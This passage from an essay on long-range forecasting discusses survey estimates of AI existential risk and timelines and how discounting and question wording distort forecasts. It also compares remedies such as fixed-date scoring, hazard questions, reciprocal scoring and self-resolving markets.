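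Individual forecasters differ far more. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent, so their odds differed by a factor of about 200. Someone who shared the sceptics' belief would have to discount future rewards by about 10 percent a year to report 20 percent, and would also have to expect a reward after an existential catastrophe. According to a comment on the survey of AI safety leaders, one in 20 XPT participants put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 37 percent or more, and one in 20 put it at about one in a million or less, not counting seven people who answered zero.

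Wording can matter much more than time preference. Grace and colleagues cite a finding that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. They gave much lower figures when they saw the odds of other rare events as examples. Experts may be less easily swayed, but anyone trying to improve these forecasts would do better to start with the wording than with discount rates.

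### Whom to trust on long-run risk

If people who forecast well over a few years agreed about the long-run risk, their view would deserve extra weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared people's accuracy on the 38 of 172 XPT questions that had resolved with their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI, and found almost no correlation.

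This is a weak test because the groups differed little in measured skill, so a real link between skill and beliefs about risk would be hard to find. Superforecasters and experts had nearly the same accuracy, and the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

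The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the AI progress that occurred, but this success may owe something to a general expectation of rapid change, which would make it a weaker reason to trust their view of the danger. Different experts answered the questions about climate technology, but they also expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. For example, green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50.

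The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so they should now expect advanced AI sooner, but that change alone would not bring their risk estimates close to the experts'. Even assuming advanced AI would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, while the experts gave 2 percent without assuming any arrival date. The remaining disagreement is about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it, and scores on mathematics benchmarks provide little evidence about either question.

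XPT participants who were better at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The best fifth of AI experts at this task gave a median probability of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all AI experts, but that top group had only five people. Hadshar and the Institute also point out that superforecasters did better than experts at the task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts together.

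Experienced forecasters also disagree with one another. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, another forecasting group, gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, would take over by 2100. The superforecasters in the XPT gave 2.13 percent on a different question, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, but that difference probably does not explain the whole gap.

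More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. The 22 people in the later project looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds about the long-run risk. Discussing these questions did not substantially change either side's view.

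### Unreliable numbers and the case for precaution

A probability estimate can be high enough to justify action even if it is too unreliable to distinguish between 1 and 10 percent. Sarma and colleagues compare planning for advanced AI with planning for a war over Taiwan, which governments prepare for without agreeing on how likely it is. MIT's study argues that most established risk management systems would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable.

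The case for precaution also depends on how much people value preventing future harm. With 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction corresponds to about 30 million expected deaths, and the experts' 3 percent chance to 240 million. If the extinction came in 2100 and a government discounted deaths at 3 percent a year, it would divide either figure by about nine. That is slightly more than the eightfold difference between the two groups' estimates, and better forecasting cannot determine whether the government should discount at all. Counting the people who would otherwise have been born later would make the loss far greater.

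None of this is a reason to overstate the probability. Hoga and Lehmann argue that a cautious person can start from an unbiased estimate and then choose the safer option. If forecasters raise their figures to encourage caution and officials then add a safety margin, they count the same concern twice.

The XPT's participants seem to have distinguished how likely a risk was from how much money it should receive. When Hadshar and colleagues at the Institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as an AI one. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons and the second most to AI in their final answers. They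 may have thought that AI was receiving too little money for its level of risk, even if that risk was low.

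## Ways of asking and rewarding that reduce the distortion

Paying forecasters on a fixed date removes an impatient forecaster's incentive to report early dates. Asking about several periods makes the length of each period harder to overlook. Each method corrects only one of these distortions, and neither helps much when forecasters expect to die before their answers can be scored.

### Four remedies for the incentive

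Hoga and Lehmann discuss four ways to deal with the incentive to report early dates, and find drawbacks in all of them.

The most direct way to reduce the distortion is to make later scores worth more. If a forecaster discounts at a rate r, organisers can multiply a score paid after t years by e^(rt), which cancels her discount of e^(−rt). For the forecaster who believes a technology has a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2060, assumes a constant hazard rate and discounts at 3 percent, a score paid at the end of 2060 would have to count about 2.8 times as much as one paid today. The timing of a score would then no longer affect its value to her, and her best report would be 40 percent instead of 54.7 percent.

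The trouble is that organisers don't know her discount rate. The table shows her best report if they assume 3 percent and are wrong.

| Her actual discount rate | Best report with ordinary scores | Best report if scores grow by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0% | 28.6% |
| 1% | 44.6% | 32.0% |
| 3% | 54.7% | 40.0% |
| 5% | 65.2% | 49.6% |
| 10% | 86.5% | 75.0% |

The adjustment works only for people who discount at exactly 3 percent. A perfectly patient forecaster, who would have been honest without it, now gains by understating the chance of arrival, because a late score is worth more to her than an early one. The interest that some prediction markets pay on open positions, which Maresca tested in a simulation, has the same limitation. Organisers can't rely on asking people for their discount rates, since anyone who exaggerated would get a larger payment. To offset the experimental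 average of 33 percent a year, a $10 prize today would have to grow to about $163,000 by the end of 2060.

Hoga and Lehmann prefer to score on fixed dates. Instead of asking when China will invade Taiwan, for example, organisers can ask whether it will have invaded by a certain 1 January, and pay nobody until then. An invasion the week after the question opens would not bring the payment forward. For a date t, the forecaster's expected discounted penalty becomes

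e^(−rt) × E[(G(t) − 1{T ≤ t})²]

The discount is now outside the average, so it shrinks the penalty equally whether or not the event happens. The forecaster does best by reporting what she believes, whatever her discount rate, so organisers don't need to know that rate.

A prize due at the end of 2060 may be worth too little to a forecaster now to make her do any research. Organisers can shorten the wait by adding nearer dates, such as 2030, 2040 and 2050, and paying for each answer when its date comes. But a few dates show her beliefs only roughly. If she gives a technology a 19 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 30 percent chance by 2050, nobody can tell whether she expects the other 11 points early or late in the decade. Adding more dates would show this, but would require more questions and more payments.

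Organisers who let people update their forecasts also have to decide how to count forecasts made at different times. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) note that the usual average Brier score starts with a person's first forecast, so people can improve their scores by waiting until the answer is easier to see. They recommend a strictly proper rule that accounts for timing and gives later errors more weight. On data from 9,694 forecasters in a four-year tournament, this rule and the usual one led to different conclusions about who was skilled. For a question about 2060, however, weights that rose steadily from zero would give three-quarters of the total weight to forecasts made after 2043, which are no help to anyone planning now.

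A third option is to offer no rewards. This removes the formal incentive, but it also removes a reason to make an effort. In a 2021 experiment described below, people who knew that nobody would score them made less accurate forecasts than people competing for a prize. Reputational rewards are also hard to remove. Forecasters can gain them from a correct forecast long before the organisers' chosen date, which weakens fixed-date scoring too.

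The last option is to correct the forecasts afterwards. That requires knowing how far forecasters misreport, which depends on their discount rates, their beliefs about timing and how much they value honesty. The Metaculus data can't show this for forecasts about 2060, because most forecasts in it covered only months. Forecasters can also undo the correction if they are scored on the corrected figure. If organisers convert 54.7 percent back to 40, a forecaster's best response is to report 68.7 percent, which the organisers will convert to 54.7.

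Standard corrections could increase the distortion because they target other errors. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes a tendency to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. The usual correction pushes forecasts away from 50 percent, which would move a forecast of 54.7 percent further from the 40 percent it should have been.

### Asking about more than one period

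When forecasters neglect the length of the period, changing the question helps more than changing the reward. One approach is to ask for a full distribution over dates, including the chance that the event never happens. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys who doubted machines would ever reach the milestone could then have put, for example, 20 percent on "never".

A distribution also lets researchers check a forecast sooner. If forecasters gave yearly earthquake probabilities, as Lehmann recommends, researchers could at any time compare the probabilities for the years that had passed since the forecast with what happened.

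Organisers can instead ask for the hazard in successive periods: "If the technology has not arrived by the end of 2030, what is the chance that it arrives by the end of 2040?" Suppose the forecaster says 6 percent for the four years to 2030 and 14 percent for each of the next three decades. The chance of arrival by 2060 is then

1 − 0.94 × 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86 = 40 percent

She doesn't need to know how to compound probabilities because the organisers do it for her, but her errors compound too. If each of her four answers is 5 points too high, the total comes to 53 percent. Dividing the time into shorter periods is risky for the people this method is meant to help. Over 34 yearly questions, someone who says 14 percent whether the period is ten years or one would imply a 99.4 percent chance of arrival by 2060. Asking about a few long periods is probably safer.

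Whichever form organisers choose, they can check that the answers are consistent. Some contradictions are plain errors, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2040 than by 2050. In the same 2021 experiment, 72 of 1,479 people gave logically impossible answers to at least two of ten questions, for instance by setting their 25th percentile below their 5th.

Some answers are possible but odd. A forecaster who says 19 percent by 2040 and 20 percent by 2060 is implying that, if the technology hasn't arrived by 2040, it has only about a 1 percent chance of arriving in the next twenty years. She may have a good reason, such as a belief that it will come soon or not at all. Organisers should show her the implied figure and let her decide whether to change her answers, without forcing them to fit a constant hazard rate.

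There is little evidence that these methods improve long-range forecasts. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues cite earlier research in which combined judgements became more accurate when more weight went to people whose probabilities were coherent, meaning that they obeyed the rules of probability. That supports using coherence to weight forecasters, but not the separate claim that making people more coherent improves their forecasts. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) treat coherence and accuracy as separate standards, and a forecaster can be perfectly coherent about a hazard rate that is ten times too high. Tetlock and colleagues' nuclear forecasters gave probabilities for all horizons together, yet many still seemed to adjust too little. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to give either one cumulative probability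 or a series of hazards and then compared their accuracy.

### Scoring people against one another

When a question can't be scored in time, organisers can reward forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good track records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. The organisers can pay everyone within weeks, regardless of when or whether the event happens, so discounting gives forecasters no reason to favour early dates for the event.

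The method relies on a forecaster expecting the other group to be careful, because then her best guess about their answer is also her best guess about the truth. But forecasters who agree on a careless answer earn the same reward. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case anyone who changed her answer alone would lose the prize. If everyone knows that at least one of them always works hard, and believes that hard work leads everyone to the same figure, only the last outcome remains stable. The second condition is harder to meet for forecasts of advanced AI, because people who have studied the same evidence for years disagree by decades.

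In Karger and colleagues' main test, 1,284 people made forecasts in early June 2021 about matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices on 30 June. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. They gave out a third group's prizes by lottery. Scores are in standard deviations of the lottery group, and lower scores are better.

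| What earned a prize | Median error of central forecasts | Median error of full distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Predicting the superforecasters worked as well as predicting the facts for central forecasts and slightly worse for full distributions. Both groups clearly beat the lottery group. But the test was favourable, partly because the horizon was less than four weeks. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, objects that the participants were predicting known experts, whom they may have trusted more than themselves, whereas the proposed method has equally skilled groups predict each other.

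In a second study, run in the summer of 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 and how many lives 13 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but both underestimated deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was nearly 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of that September. A forecaster who had foreseen the real numbers would have earned more by not reporting them.

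Private knowledge causes a similar problem. An engineer who knows that a promising fusion design has failed is rewarded for ignoring this if the other group won't have heard. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make such secrets rare. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent. But unpublished results from inside a company are harder to find than this example assumes.

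People may also learn to cheat. Lehmann describes an experiment with a related method in which participants played repeated rounds and soon coordinated on false answers that paid better than the truth. Participants who received a flat fee were more honest. The game made collusion easy, and telling the truth took no effort, so the result may exaggerate the danger. Still, after reviewing more than 25 such methods, Lehmann does not yet recommend using any of them in science, policy or business.

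The best-tested alternative is to tell people that honest answers will earn them the most, without explaining how. In one experiment, participants gave 44 percent of their real earnings to charity, while those facing a hypothetical choice said they would give 77 percent. Those who faced the hypothetical choice but were told that honesty would earn them more said 47 percent. Lehmann worries that the claim is often untrue and that people may stop believing it. The method also can't correct a forecaster's sincere mistakes.

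### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that uses the last forecast in place of the true outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, the last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on how much closer they came to the final forecast than the person before them did. If the chance of closing is 1 percent, about 100 people take part on average, and if the last ten receive the flat fee, each person has a 9.6 percent chance of being among them.

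The flat fee is meant to stop forecasters from misleading those who come next. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 49 percent but reports 99, as if she had seen strong evidence. If the next person knows almost nothing, believes her and turns out to be the last, the final forecast will also be about 99 percent. Because the scoring rule rewards confident agreement, her penalty falls from 0.693 to 0.055. If enough well-informed people forecast after her, their evidence outweighs her false report, and she scores better by reporting honestly.

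Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that people start from the same beliefs and that their evidence is independent given the true answer. AI forecasters mostly read the same papers and news, so if those are misleading, the final forecast will be too.

They had not tested their design, but Lehmann reviews two experiments on simpler versions of it. In one, self-settling markets estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as ordinary markets did, but so few participants passed the comprehension check that many may not have known which kind of market they were in. The other had only 78 participants, and its self-settling markets did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling a market by the evidence that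 traders submit, which would at least make their reasons public but would also let them influence the result they are betting on.

### Shorter questions as stepping stones

Organisers can also tie a distant question to one that will resolve soon. Suppose a forecaster gives a fusion milestone a 20 percent chance by 2030. She thinks commercial fusion by 2060 is 80 percent likely if the milestone comes and 30 percent likely if it doesn't. Her forecast for 2060 is then

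0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40 percent

In 2030 the organisers can score the forecaster's 20 percent forecast for the early event. Everyone can also see how she should change her 40 percent forecast for 2060, which should rise to 80 percent if the event happened and fall to 30 percent if it didn't. Those two conditional forecasts matter most, but they stay untested until 2060. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk.

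Choice-matching uses a short-range question to reward honest answers to a long-range one. In Lehmann's example, people say what share of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and also forecast a milestone for 2030. Each person's reward combines their own milestone score with the average milestone score of people who gave the same answer about 2100. A fusion sceptic expects other sceptics to forecast the milestone best, so she expects a higher reward if she answers honestly about 2100 and is grouped with them.

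This fails if people don't see the two questions as linked. A study in Warsaw paired willingness to pay for solar panels with donations to reforestation, but only 54 percent of respondents thought the two went together, and as many as 25 percent thought they went in opposite directions. Fusion has the same problem, because a person might expect an early milestone and still think fusion will never be cheap enough to matter. The milestone could also arrive at any time, so organisers should pay the reward at the end of 2030 even if the milestone is reached in 2028.

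Choosing short-term questions that will inform long-range forecasts is itself a forecasting problem. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest having forecasters predict which short-term questions other forecasters will find most informative. This would show what the group considers informative, but the group could be wrong.

### Repairing a question about AI

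Suppose a government department asks a panel, "How likely is it that AI will take over most jobs in the coming decades?" The question lacks a deadline and a definition of what counts as taking over a job. The department could fix it by adding both.

1. **Define the event.** The department must choose between what AI can do and what employers use it for. Sarma and colleagues warn that much apparent disagreement about AI comes from mixing these up. A version about ability would be: "Will an AI system on public sale have passed a test of 500 tasks, drawn at random from office occupations, in which examiners rate its work at least as good as an experienced professional's on 90 percent of them?" The department runs the test every autumn with new tasks.
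2. **Ask about several dates.** Each panellist gives a probability for the end of 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2060. Whatever remains covers later dates and "never".
3. **Check the answers.** Suppose a panellist says 20, 50, 52 and 65 percent. If AI has not passed by the start of each decade, she is implying a 37.5 percent chance in the 2030s, 4 percent in the 2040s and 27 percent in the 2050s. Asked about the lull, she finds no reason for it and raises her figure for 2050 to 60 percent.
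4. **Fix the scoring dates.** The department pays for each answer in the January after its date, even if AI passes the test in 2028.
5. **Add something that pays sooner.** Few panellists will work hard for a payment in 2061. Two separate panels can also predict each other's medians for 2050 and 2060, with prizes in 2027.
6. **Add a stepping stone.** Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own should make people reconsider long timelines. Panellists can forecast whether this will happen by the end of 2028, and give their probability for 2040 in either case.

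The new question still leaves some distortion. A panellist who has publicly predicted early success will get the credit as soon as AI passes, which gives her some reason to lean that way. The department can keep individual forecasts secret until the scoring date, but it can't stop her from posting her own. If she sees a 10 percent chance that such AI, once it arrives, would leave nobody able or willing to pay her, her best report for 2060 falls from 65 to 62.6 percent. The prizes in 2027 don't have that problem, but they reward any mistake that the two panels share. And if 2060 feels unreal to her, paying her to report honestly won't correct the distortion, because the feeling changes what she believes.
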